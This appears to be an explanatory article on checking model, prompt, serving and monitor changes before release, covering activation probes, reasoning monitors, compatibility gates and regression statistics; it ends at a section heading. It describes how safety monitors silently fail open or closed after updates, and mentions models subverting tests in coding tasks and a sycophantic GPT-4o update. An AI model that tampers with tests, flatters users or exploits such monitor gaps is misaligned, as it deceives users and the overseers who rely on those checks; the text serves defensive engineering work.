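# Checking changes to a deployed AI system before release: weights, scaffolding and monitors

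## The parts of a deployed AI system and what a change must not break

A deployed AI system consists of a language model and the parts a company adds to it: written instructions, tools, the software that runs the model on its hardware, and safeguards that inspect its inputs and outputs. Companies replace these parts on different schedules. A safeguard that worked with the old version of a part may work less well with the new one, often without any error message. Checks before release are meant to find such problems while the old version is still running.

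A component is a part of the system that its operator can replace separately. The weights are the learned numbers that determine what the model computes. The scaffolding is the prompts, tools, memory and program code through which people use the model; *SIA* (2026) defines it as every part of an agent that is fixed code rather than model output. A monitor is a component that inspects the model's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or internal numbers, and flags or blocks what looks harmful. A safety layer is anything the operator relies on to prevent or catch harm, including monitors, permissions, sandboxes and the refusals that developers train into the model. Those refusals are part of the weights, so replacing the weights also replaces a safety layer.

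### One request, from prompt to reply

In this invented example, whose numbers are all illustrative, a software company offers its customers a coding assistant. The assistant runs on model A, and the company wants to move it to the newer model B without changing its tools. The assistant has two monitors. One is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text), with a threshold at which it flags 1% of harmless prompts. The other is a separate language model that reads the reasoning the assistant writes before acting.

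A customer asks the assistant to fix a failing test. The scaffolding puts the system prompt, a fixed text stating the task and its rules, in front of the request. The serving software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and runs the model on them. As the model processes the prompt, the probe turns the activations at one layer into a single score. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes the score as w · x + b, where x is the list of activations and w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples. If the score reaches the threshold, the system refuses the request or passes it to a check that uses more computation. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study that informed the probes now running in Gemini,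 presents this as their main attraction.

If the probe flags nothing, the model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, a structured request to run the test suite. Code in the scaffolding parses the call, checks it against the assistant's permissions, runs the command in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and adds the result to the conversation. The model then takes another step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this cycle the agentic loop and uses it to distinguish an agent from a single prompt. Meanwhile, the second monitor reads the reasoning alongside the actions, looking for problems such as a plan to edit the test instead of the faulty code. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a language model that read another model's reasoning caught it subverting tests in coding tasks. The company's later *Evaluating chain-of-thought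 monitorability* (2025) adds that reading the reasoning can work far better than watching actions and outputs alone. When the model makes no further tool calls, the scaffolding extracts the reply and shows it to the customer.

The parts of a real safeguard can depend on each other more than this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, a separate language model. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. A change of model can therefore affect the final score even though the second classifier reads only text, because more than half the weight is on a probe fitted to Sonnet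 4.5's activations.

### What can change

| Component | Usual changes | Safety layers most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | fine-tuning, a new model version, quantization | trained refusals, activation probes, monitors of reasoning |
| Prompts and tools | an edited system prompt, a new tool, wider permissions, different handling of memory | permissions, sandbox, any monitor that now meets unfamiliar text |
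| Serving software | new routing, compiler, sampling code or hardware | activation probes, and anything that depends on the exact output |
| Monitors | a new classifier, a retrained probe, a moved threshold | the monitor itself and whatever acts on its flags |

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new examples. LoRA, a common form that takes relatively little compute, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small added set, called an adapter, which the operator can run beside the model or merge into it. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, for instance in 8 or 4 bits each instead of 16, so that the model needs less memory. Developers also train adapters on top of quantized models. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested probes against twelve updates of these kinds. A new model version usually changes more, since it can alter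 the model's format as well as its weights. One public update listed in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 32,768 tokens.

A change to the prompt can be a single line. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one example. On 16 April 2026, the company shipped an instruction in the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding product, limiting the assistant to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final reply. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two model versions, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

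Serving software is the easiest part to forget because changing it leaves the weights untouched, but a change there can still alter what the model writes. In August 2025, a faulty configuration on some of Anthropic's servers occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, and some users who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

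### Compatibility

Compatibility is the property that, after a change, every safety layer still meets the requirement that the operator has set for it. A claim of compatibility therefore needs a list behind it, naming the layers, the requirement for each, and the exact combination of versions. "Model B is compatible" says very little until someone supplies that list. For the coding assistant it might look like this:

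| Safety layer | Requirement after the move to model B |
|---|---|
| Trained refusals | B refuses at least 98% of a fixed set of requests for malware |
| Activation probe | flags between 0.5% and 2% of harmless prompts, and at least 80% of harmful ones |
| Reasoning monitor | flags at least 90% of test sessions in which the assistant tampers with tests, and at most 1% of harmless sessions |
| Permissions | the assistant cannot change the main branch of the code without a person's approval |
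| Sandbox | programs inside it have no network connection |

A change must meet the requirement in every row of the table. A better score in one row does not make up for a failure in another, so an average over the rows would be the wrong summary.

This is separate from the general quality of the system. Model B may write better code than model A and still leave the probe nearly useless. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) measured task success and safety separately on a simulated robot arm over six rounds of upgrades. When every new version went straight into use, the robot completed 72.9% of its tasks, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. When each version first had to pass checks on its interface, the policies that constrain it, its behaviour and its means of recovering from failure, task success was 67.4% and no unsafe version became active.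 Results from simulated robots are weak evidence about language models, but they show how a team that looks only at task success could prefer the worse procedure. The Claude Code instruction is an example of the reverse, in which coding quality fell and the complaints had nothing to do with safeguards.

Compatibility does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. The list may leave out a hazard, or the requirements may suit only the old model. If B can write working exploits and A could not, a probe that catches 80% of harmful prompts leaves more danger in the remaining 20% than it did before. OpenAI's evaluations left out a hazard in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model noticeably sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, but OpenAI's *Expanding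 on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that none of the evaluations used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy.

### Threshold, error rates and AUROC

Requirements for a monitor usually concern how often it flags harmless and harmful items. Suppose the system flags every prompt that scores at or above a threshold T of 60. In the invented scores below, the move to model B raises every score by 15 points, while the probe and the threshold stay the same.

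| Prompts | Scores with model A | Flagged | Scores with model B | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmless | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 45, 55, 70 | 1 | 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 60, 70, 85 | 3 |
| 5 harmful | 50, 65, 75, 80, 82 | 4 | 65, 80, 90, 95, 97 | 5 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags, which is 10% with model A (1 of 10). The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful items that it flags, which is 80% with model A (4 of 5). The two rates together are the monitor's operating point. The operator can trade one against the other by moving the threshold. With model A, T = 50 would catch all five harmful prompts but flag two harmless ones, while T = 72 would flag no harmless prompts but miss two harmful ones.

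AUROC uses no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The table gives 5 × 10 = 50 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. Model A scores the harmful prompt higher in 47 of them, so its AUROC is 47/50 = 0.94. A value of 1 would mean perfect separation, and random scores would give 0.5.

With model B the AUROC is still 0.94, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change how any two scores compare. But the false-positive rate has tripled to 30%, and the true-positive rate has risen to 100%, so someone watching only the true-positive rate would think the monitor had improved. If the scores had fallen by 15 points instead, the monitor would flag no harmless prompts and only three of the five harmful ones, and the AUROC would still be 0.94. Shire and Kim say that a monitor "fails closed" when its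 false-positive rate at least doubles and "fails open" when it drops to half or less. They observed the effect in real models. In their worst case, a probe set to flag 1% of harmless prompts flagged 1.01% before an update and 15.12% after it, or about 10,000 and 151,000 flags per million harmless prompts. Yet the AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons in their main set.

Ten harmless prompts can illustrate a false-positive rate, but they are far too few to measure one of 1%. Even with 1,000 prompts, a true rate of 1% would produce about ten flags, with a standard deviation of about three. Companies with a lot of traffic can use larger samples, though live conversations aren't labeled as harmful or harmless. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production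 traffic in a shadow run, in which it processed live conversations without affecting any outcome. Both figures are shares of all conversations, including harmful ones, so they only approximate a false-positive rate. The approximation is good as long as nearly all the requests are harmless.

### The usual order of work

Most published procedures follow roughly the same steps. Someone proposes a change, and the team finds out what depends on the part being changed, tests the new combination of parts, and decides whether to release it. If they do, they release it in stages and keep a way to roll it back.

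The proposal names the component and its old and new versions. Without this information, nobody can tell which configuration a test result belongs to. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a tool, AgentRiskBOM, that keeps a versioned record of an agent's permissions, tools, memory access and approval rules, so that a reviewer can see what new powers a version would bring. Some changes arrive without a proposal. If the company rents its model, the provider may update it without telling the company. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) tries to solve this problem from the customer's side.

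To find the dependencies, the team asks what each safety layer reads and which model version its makers fitted it to. The probe in the example reads activations, and Duan describes its reliance on them as an "implicit contract" that the model's internal representation will stay stable. The reasoning monitor reads text, which makes it easier to carry over, though B may reason in a different style or at a different length. Neither model comes with a declared interface, a checkable written statement of what other components may assume about it, so the team has to work out the dependencies itself. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a strict rule for a monitor that compares an agent's reasoning with a recorded baseline. When the model version changes, the baseline becomes void, and the operator suspends the agent until a new validation produces another. The rule is safe, but customers can't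 use the coding assistant while it is suspended.

Tests should then run on the assembled system. The GPT-4o update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. At the time, OpenAI routinely checked updates with automated evaluations, hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety evaluations that could block a launch, and a trial with a small number of users. Some of the expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the trial users liked it, and later called that the wrong decision.

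It helps to set the release criteria before the results come in. *Test Before You Deploy* calls such criteria compatibility gates. A release goes ahead only if it meets stated standards for safety and performance, with separate tests for each category of risk. In exploratory trials on several model versions, these targeted tests found regressions that the overall metrics had missed. For the coding assistant, the table of requirements above would serve as the gate.

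Developers usually release a new version gradually, even after it passes its checks. They often use a canary release, which gives the version to a small share of users first, with a rule for when to stop the rollout. After the problems with its system prompt, Anthropic promised to use gradual rollouts and waiting periods for any change that might make Claude Code less capable. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every edit to the prompt.

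Teams also need to prepare for rollback. OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday and by Sunday knew that it had a problem. It patched the system prompt that night, which reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the old model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In the robot simulations of Qin and colleagues, rollback succeeded in 79.8% of the cases where behaviour drifted after activation. Rolling back also changes a component, with the same dependencies as any other change. If the coding assistant's team has refitted its probe to model B and discarded the old one, restoring model A leaves it with a probe that nobody has tested on it. The team therefore has to store A's weights together with the probe, threshold and prompt that went with them.

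## Why learned parts have no declared interface

Programmers can often replace one part of an ordinary program without retesting everything around it, because somebody has written down what the part needs and what it delivers. The simplest such description is a type. If a programmer declares that a function takes a whole number and returns a date, the compiler rejects a replacement that returns text, before anyone runs the program.

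A function's type doesn't specify everything the function does, so programmers can add conditions. A precondition is what the caller must ensure, and a postcondition is what the function must then guarantee. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, compares the pair to an agreement with a courier in Paris. The client hands over a package of at most 5 kg and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. The bug is in the caller if the precondition fails, and in the function if the precondition holds but the postcondition fails. Under Meyer's "No Hidden Clauses" rule, a caller who meets the stated conditions has no further obligations. A new function can therefore replace an old one if its precondition is no stricter and its postcondition guarantees at least as much. Liskov and Wing, in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping*, state a similar principle for types, that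 any property proved for objects of a type should also hold for objects of its subtypes.

Version numbers give the same information in short form. *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* (SemVer) requires developers to declare a public interface and then number their releases X.Y.Z. A bug fix that doesn't change the interface raises Z, a backward-compatible addition raises Y, and a change that breaks existing uses raises X. A program that needs version 1.5 of a library can therefore accept 1.6 but not 2.0.

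Even in ordinary software, these promises sometimes fail. In a chapter on dependency management on the website of Google's Abseil code library, Google engineers call a version number the maintainer's estimate. They argue that nobody can prove compatibility from the interface alone, because it depends on how people use the library. They cite Hyrum's Law, which holds that with enough users, somebody will come to depend on every observable behaviour of a system. For example, a new log format can break a program that reads the logs, even if the interface never mentioned them. Still, an ordinary library has a declared interface that most users keep to, and when something breaks, engineers can work out whether the library or its user departed from it, whereas a language model has no declared interface to compare against.

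### The assume-guarantee rule

Computer scientists have a rule for replacing parts safely. Suppose that part M works whenever an assumption C holds, and that the new part N guarantees C. Then M works with N. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write ⟨C, M, P⟩ for the claim that any system which contains M and satisfies C also has the property P. With different letters, their rule is:

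⟨C, M, P⟩ and ⟨true, N, C⟩ together imply ⟨true, M ∥ N, P⟩.

Here, "true" means that a claim needs no assumption, and M ∥ N means the two parts running together. The rule saves work because nobody has to test M and N together. The makers of M establish ⟨C, M, P⟩ once, and after that, anyone replacing N only has to check that the new part satisfies C.

Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the rule to a system that steers an airplane along a taxiway. A neural network uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading, and a controller steers by those estimates. The property P is that the plane stays within 8 metres of the line and never turns more than 35 degrees from it. The controller is ordinary code, and the researchers could write a simple model of the plane's motion. An algorithm could therefore work backwards from the unsafe states to derive the weakest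 possible C, which describes every sequence of estimates that keeps the plane safe. In the coarsest version, C had 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and the motion model. C also allows some wrong estimates. When the plane is at least 2.7 metres to one side and has turned more than about 12 degrees, three of the nine possible estimates are safe, and two of those are wrong.

The other half of the rule requires proof that the network always meets C. Păsăreanu and colleagues call this infeasible because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings accurately. They proposed checking the network's estimates against C while the plane moves. In a probabilistic model based on 11,108 images, the plane stayed safe with this check in place. But the probability that the network would violate C at some point approached 1 as the run got longer, more slowly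 for a more accurate network. So the plane needs a safe response, such as stopping, for when an estimate violates C.

### Trying the rule on a monitor and a model

For the coding assistant, let M be the activation probe, N be model B, and P be the probe's requirement in the compatibility table. The probe's makers never wrote down C. They fitted w and b to labelled examples from model A, which produced numbers that worked but didn't show under what conditions they would keep working.

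One can try to write C afterwards. The probe works with model B exactly when at least 80% of harmful prompts, and between 0.5% and 2% of harmless ones, produce activations x for which the score w · x + b reaches the threshold T. This is correct, but it only repeats P. To check whether model B satisfies it, the team has to run the probe on model B, which is the joint test that the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. The condition also depends on identifying harmful prompts, and if anyone could define those precisely enough for a program to recognise them, the company wouldn't need a probe. Sculley, Holt and colleagues made the general point in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper from Google, that developers need machine learning in exactly those cases where they can't express the desired behaviour in code without relying on data.

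C is no easier to write for the reasoning monitor. It might be that when the assistant is about to tamper with a test, its written reasoning shows this in words the monitor picks up. The team can only learn which words those are by running the monitor. In the airplane case, M was ordinary code that an algorithm could analyse, but both of the assistant's monitors are learned, so the team has neither C nor a proof that model B meets it.

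A weaker version of the rule uses probabilities. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, defines a contract as an assumption and a guarantee, and computes the probability that a run from a given distribution satisfies it. If C fails in at most a share ε of runs, and M breaks its contract in at most a share δ, then M and N work together in at least 1 − ε − δ of them. With ε = 2% and δ = 1%, that gives 97%. But both shares have to come from the same distribution, and an attacker will look for the other 3%. A run in which the assumption fails also counts as satisfying the contract, so a monitor whose contract assumes English reasoning would have a perfect record with a model that reasons only in Chinese.

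### Format, behaviour and internal representation

A component can rely on three things about a model: its output format, its behaviour, and its internal representation. A team checks each of these differently.

Format is the easiest to check, because a program can check it exactly on every output while the system is running. The coding assistant's scaffolding might require each tool call to be in JSON, a text notation for structured data, with the command in a top-level field. In the trial that *Test Before You Deploy* describes, Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its JSON output in an extra object containing metadata. A parser that looked for the command field at the top level would not find it. This usually causes an error that somebody notices. The mismatch is more dangerous if the permission check and the program that runs the command use different parsers, because the check may miss a command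 that the program then runs.

Behaviour covers what the output does, such as whether the model refuses a request or writes correct code. A team can check it only on a sample. One prompt in the same trial had missing data. Claude Haiku 3.5 generated the JSON anyway, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty JSON because of security concerns. An empty object is valid JSON, so a format check would let it through. A newer model may also not behave better in the respect a team needs. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on tasks in which an agent receives something like a session token or a signed web link from one tool and has to use it later, unchanged to the last byte and before it expires. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, at 77.8%, and larger or newer models were not consistently better. The benchmark checks each case exactly, by comparing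 hashes and using a simulated clock, but the success rate is still an estimate from the cases tested.

A model's internal representation is the way it encodes information in its activations. Developers rarely document it, yet an activation probe depends on it completely. Duan found that probes fitted before an update often failed after fine-tuning but rarely after quantization. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) aims to reduce this dependence with probes that compare activations to those of chosen anchor examples. A company that rents its model usually can't see the activations, in which case only the provider can run or recheck such a probe.

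### Undeclared consumers

Sculley and colleagues identified most of this problem when writing about systems such as ad ranking and spam filters. A learned model mixes its input signals, so if the distribution of one signal changes, the best weights for all the others may change too. Changing the learning settings or the selection of data may have the same effect. They called this the CACE principle, or "Changing Anything Changes Everything."

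An improved component can therefore make the whole system worse. Suppose the coding assistant's probe misses 20% of harmful sessions and its reasoning monitor misses 10%. If the misses are independent, 2% of harmful sessions get past both. Replacing the probe with one that misses only 15% raises that figure to 10% if the new probe misses every session the reasoning monitor misses.

The paper's other lasting idea is the undeclared consumer, a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the people who maintain the model. For example, the coding assistant might write its probe scores to a log, and the company's fraud team might, without telling anyone, review every account with a score of 60 or more. In the invented scores used earlier, the move to model B added 15 points to each prompt's score. The assistant's team could correct for this by raising its threshold to 75, but the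 fraud team would still use 60 and would have three times as many harmless customers to investigate. Sculley and colleagues warn that even correcting a badly calibrated signal can harm a system that had adapted to the error.

They suggest restricting access, so that consumers have to request it and are thereby declared. They also suggest keeping a frozen, versioned copy of a signal until someone has vetted the new one, although the copy may go out of date and takes work to maintain. Another of their complaints, that systems store predictions as bare numbers, is easy to address. If each logged score included the versions of the model and the probe that produced it, the fraud team could at least see that something had changed.

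*Hidden Technical Debt* is based on experience and contains no experiments, and its "everything" is a warning about effects that nobody can rule out in advance. Later measurements, such as Duan's, show that some kinds of change do far less damage than others. Later work has also added contracts for the parts of a system that people can describe exactly. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) presents ContrAgent, which expresses rules about an agent's tool calls as assumptions and guarantees. One rule might require the coding assistant to run the tests after its last edit and before it proposes a merge. ContrAgent turns each rule into a finite automaton, a simple machine that changes state as tool calls arrive and can report a violation. The rules don't depend on which model makes the calls, so they remain usable after a model upgrade. On four benchmarks, ContrAgent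 was competitive with model-based monitors and took far less time per call. However, it can only enforce rules about tool calls, so it can't detect a lie in the agent's final reply.

*ECM Contracts* (2026), which deals with robots and other embodied agents, brings the known consumers into the upgrade rule itself. An upgrade is compatible if

DepSat ∧ DepPreserve ∧ PermDeltaSafe ∧ ResDeltaSafe ∧ RecDeltaSafe.

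DepSat means that the new version has what it needs to run, and DepPreserve means that it keeps the contracts that a listed set of dependents relies on. The other three terms cover changes in permissions, resources and recovery from failure. An upgrade that fails one of these goes to a further check instead of being blocked. The accompanying text adds that if the new version alters behavioural assumptions, planner models that rely on it may need rechecking. The formula has no separate term for this condition, although it is the one that concerns learned parts most directly. The set of dependents can only include those somebody knows about, so the fraud team would be missing from it.

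### A dependency table for the coding assistant

Compilers and build tools automatically trace dependencies in ordinary code. Sculley and colleagues noted that tools for tracing dependencies on data were much rarer, and the one they described relied on engineers to label each data source and feature. The coding assistant's team has to build its table by hand. Each row is a part of the system, each column is a safety layer, and each cell records what that layer assumes about that part.

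| Part that changes | Trained refusals | Activation probe | Reasoning monitor | Permissions | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The new weights contain refusals at least as good | Harmful prompts still score above the threshold and harmless ones below it | The model writes down what it is about to do, in a familiar style | Tool calls keep the format that the permission check parses | The model cannot write code that escapes |
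| System prompt | No instruction makes the model more compliant | The prompt is the one used when setting the threshold | No instruction shortens or hides the reasoning | none | none |
| Tools and their code | The model also refuses requests that arrive inside tool results | Harmful requests arrive in the customer's prompt, which the probe scores | The monitor receives every step | Every call passes through the permission check | Every tool runs inside the sandbox |
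| Serving software | Sampling settings match those in the refusal tests | The probe receives the same layer at the same precision | The reasoning arrives complete | Tool calls arrive complete | none |
| Either monitor | none | The reasoning monitor catches much of what the probe misses | The probe catches much of what the reasoning monitor misses | none | none |

When someone proposes a change, the team reads along the row for that part. The move to model B affects all five layers, and the kind of assumption in each cell determines the check. The permissions cell contains an assumption about format, so the team can collect tool calls from model B and run them through the parser. The refusals cell contains one about behaviour, so the team repeats its malware requests and counts the refusals. The probe cell contains one about internal representation, which nobody can inspect directly, so the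 team scores labelled prompts on model B and recalculates the error rates.

An edit to the system prompt needs less work. Suppose the company adds an instruction to keep all text short, including the reasoning. According to the row, this could affect the refusals, the probe and the reasoning monitor. The monitor is the obvious concern because it will have less text to check. The team can skip the permission and sandbox tests if code enforces both layers. If only a sentence in the system prompt protects the main branch, the "none" in the permissions cell is wrong.

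The columns help find the cause after something has gone wrong. If the probe's false alarms triple in a week when nobody changed the weights, its column lists the other possible causes, such as a new system prompt or a different numerical precision.

Six of the 25 cells are marked "none", and these deserve as much suspicion as the rest because the team will run no tests for them. The table covers one change at a time, so a release that changes both the prompt and the model still needs a test of the combination. Undeclared consumers have no column until someone finds them, and the access records for the logs are a good place to start looking.

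### Contracts written by the customer

The team still has to turn the sentences in the table into tests. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li propose a way to do this for companies that rent their model from a provider. The customer writes the interface because the provider doesn't declare one.

The process starts with production contracts, explicit rules for the model's behaviour with measurable limits. The customer then groups test prompts by the risk they represent, runs each prompt several times, and records the results with the model's name and the time. A compatibility gate compares each group's results with its limit and holds the update for review if any group fails. The customer may then adapt the prompt, revise the workflow or switch to a fallback, and test again. In one example, an assistant that writes backend code must pass more than 95% of the database logic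 tests as well as certain mandatory tests, follow the JSON format every time, and commit no security violations.

Scoring groups of prompts separately can reveal failures that the total hides. Suppose a suite has 100 prompts, 10 of which test JSON output. The old model passes all 10 and 85 of the others. The new model passes 6 of the 10 and 89 of the others. Both score 95%, so a team that looked only at the total would release a model that fails four of the ten JSON prompts.

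The three authors tried their method by hand on seven Claude models: Haiku 3.5, Opus 3, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts on authentication, data validation and structured output, and ran each one three to five times through the web interface. Authentication and SQL functions were stable across the models, but structured output varied more. Besides the wrapped and empty JSON, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of the requested Python, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing items. Some models added explanations when told to return only code. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next.

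This shows that a small team can write such contracts and that models do differ on them, but not much more. The web interface hides the exact model version and its settings, and several comparisons, such as Haiku with Opus, are between different products rather than successive versions of one. The authors suspect that an unannounced infrastructure change caused the database failure, but they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so chance could explain it. Five runs give very weak statistical evidence, since a prompt that fails 45% of the time will still pass all five about once in twenty tries. The paper gives no overall scores alongside the results for each group, so readers can't check whether an average would have hidden the regressions. The authors acknowledge that they set their limits by intuition, and they report no case in which a gate with limits fixed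 beforehand stopped an actual update.

The method also covers only part of the assume-guarantee rule. The contract serves as C, and the tests are evidence that the new model meets it. The method does not show that C is sufficient, meaning that the application and its safety layers will work whenever the model meets the contract. In the coding assistant, the activation probe could stop working even if the new model fully met a contract requiring correct code and valid JSON.

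### Behaviour that nobody listed

A contract covers only the behaviour that someone thought of. *Test Before You Deploy* concedes this. It builds its prompts around "anticipated failure modes" and says that natural-language prompts do not yet have an equivalent to the coverage methods of ordinary software testing. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update reached users partly because of such a gap in coverage.

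Ordinary software has the same weakness, as Hyrum's Law implies. Google's answer is an approach that the Abseil chapter calls "Live at Head", in which anyone changing code runs the tests of all the visible programs that depend on it to find out what breaks. The person making the change no longer has to imagine every use, because each dependent team has already written tests for the behaviour it cares about. The coding assistant's company could do the same by having the owners of the probe, the reasoning monitor, the permissions and the fraud review each contribute tests to the gate. The list would still be incomplete, but it would no longer be limited to what one person could think of. The chapter describes the approach as resource-intensive and largely unproven outside a single organisation. To follow it, an outside provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI would have to run its customers' private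 tests before every update.

Another partial answer is to list what the system may do instead of what it must not do. A permission check that allows only a fixed set of commands also stops harmful commands that nobody foresaw, whichever model issues them. This works well for an action like changing the main branch, but badly for actions whose effects depend on their content, which a coding assistant performs constantly. For example, an assistant with permission to run the test suite can put almost any program inside a test, and the check examines only the command that starts the tests.

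## Comparing new weights with old ones

A team that replaces a model's weights has to recheck the model's refusals, usually with a regression test. This test runs a fixed set of cases on the old and new versions to find what became worse. The same method works for code quality, the format of tool calls, or any other behaviour the team can score.

### The steps of a regression test

The team begins by storing the exact text of each test case's prompt, along with the system prompt, tool definitions and sampling settings, and uses them unchanged for both versions. If the coding assistant's team shortened the system prompt between the two runs, it couldn't tell whether the prompt or model B had caused a difference. The cases also have to stay out of the new model's training data, or the model may score well only because it has seen them before.

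The team then runs both versions on every case several times. It reruns model A instead of reusing last year's stored replies, because those may come from different serving software. One grader scores all the replies. If the grader is a person, it helps to hide which version wrote which reply. The team compares the two scores for each case and decides separately for each category.

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) suggests six categories of failure for fields such as clinical research: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability under change, and adversarial misuse. Some of these failures are much worse than others, so they need different limits. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) scores a deployed system by U − λC, where U is the value of the tasks it completes correctly, C is its costs, and λ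 converts costs into units of value. C includes failures with a defensible price, such as a mistaken refund. A severe clinical error has no such price, so it is left out of C. Instead, its probability per request, p, must satisfy p ≤ ε, and a system that exceeds this limit is unacceptable whatever its score.

### A better average with 40 new failures

Suppose the coding assistant's team has a broad set of 2,000 harmful prompts. Model A refuses 1,900 of them and model B refuses 1,920. In this invented example, the results for individual prompts are:

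| | B refuses | B answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 1,860 | 40 | 1,900 |
| A answers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 1,920 | 80 | 2,000 |

The new version's refusal rate is 96%, up from 95%. But 40 of the 80 prompts it answers are negative flips, cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not. Half of its failures are therefore new, which the two averages don't show.

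Some researchers define the negative flip rate as negative flips divided by all cases, which gives 40/2,000 = 2.0%. Others divide by only the cases the old version got right, which gives 40/1,900 = 2.1%. The share of cases whose outcome changes in either direction is (40 + 60)/2,000 = 5%. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, calls this share churn.

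McNemar's test checks whether the improvement in the average could be chance. It uses only the 100 prompts whose outcome changed. If the update had no tendency in either direction, each of them would be equally likely to change for better or worse, like a coin toss. With b negative flips and c positive ones, the statistic is

(b − c)²/(b + c) = (40 − 60)²/100 = 4,

which gives a p-value of about 0.046. This formula is an approximation. The exact probability that 100 fair tosses split at least as unevenly as 40 to 60 is 0.057, so the evidence for an improvement is borderline. A test that ignored the pairing and simply compared 95% with 96% would give 0.13. Pairing helps because the 1,900 prompts with unchanged outcomes no longer add noise.

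The test compares only the numbers of the two kinds of flip. With 60 of each, the statistic would be zero, even though B would have 60 new failures. The test also doesn't account for the prompts' topics. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 prompts ask for ransomware, and these account for 32 of the 40 negative flips but only 2 of the positive ones. Refusals of ransomware requests then fall from 190 (95%) to 160 (80%), while refusals of the other 1,800 prompts rise from 1,710 to 1,760. A gate for each category would stop this release. Somebody should also read the replies behind all 40 negative flips, which takes an afternoon at most.

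### How much loss is acceptable

A team that wants to release model B needs evidence that B is not much worse than A. A non-significant p-value doesn't provide this, because a small test rarely finds a significant difference. In a non-inferiority test, the team decides in advance the largest loss it would accept, called the margin. B passes if the confidence interval for the change excludes losses of that size or larger.

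For paired results on N prompts, the change in the refusal rate is (c − b)/N, and its standard error is about √(b + c − (b − c)²/N)/N. In the example, the change is +1.0 percentage point with a standard error of 0.5, so the 90% interval runs from +0.2 to +1.8 points. With a margin of 1 point, B passes on the full set. On the ransomware prompts, the interval runs from about −19.5 to −10.5 points, so B fails.

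Small categories often can't pass even if the refusal rate hasn't changed. With 50 prompts and two flips each way, the 90% interval is about 6.6 points on either side of zero. For an 80% chance of passing with a 1-point margin, an unchanged refusal rate and 5% churn, a category needs about 3,100 prompts. If the release depended on 20 independent categories, each with that 80% chance, a harmless update would pass them all only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). Teams therefore need large test sets, wide margins or a short list of categories that can block a release.

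Kaya used an equivalence margin of ±5 points. When a 4-bit copy of the small model Llama-3.2-3B had to continue replies that already began compliantly, the 90% interval from an automated grader was −3.0 to +3.0 points, which counts as equivalent. The interval from human labels, which covered fewer replies, was −9.1 to +10.7 points, which includes zero but does not rule out a large loss.

Setting the margin requires a judgement about harm. If the system receives a million harmful requests a year, a 1-point drop in its refusal rate means it answers 10,000 more of them. Small losses can also accumulate. Five updates that each lose 0.9 points would all pass a 1-point margin but together lose 4.5 points. A fixed requirement, such as the assistant's rule that B must refuse at least 98% of malware requests, prevents this gradual decline.

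### Repeated runs

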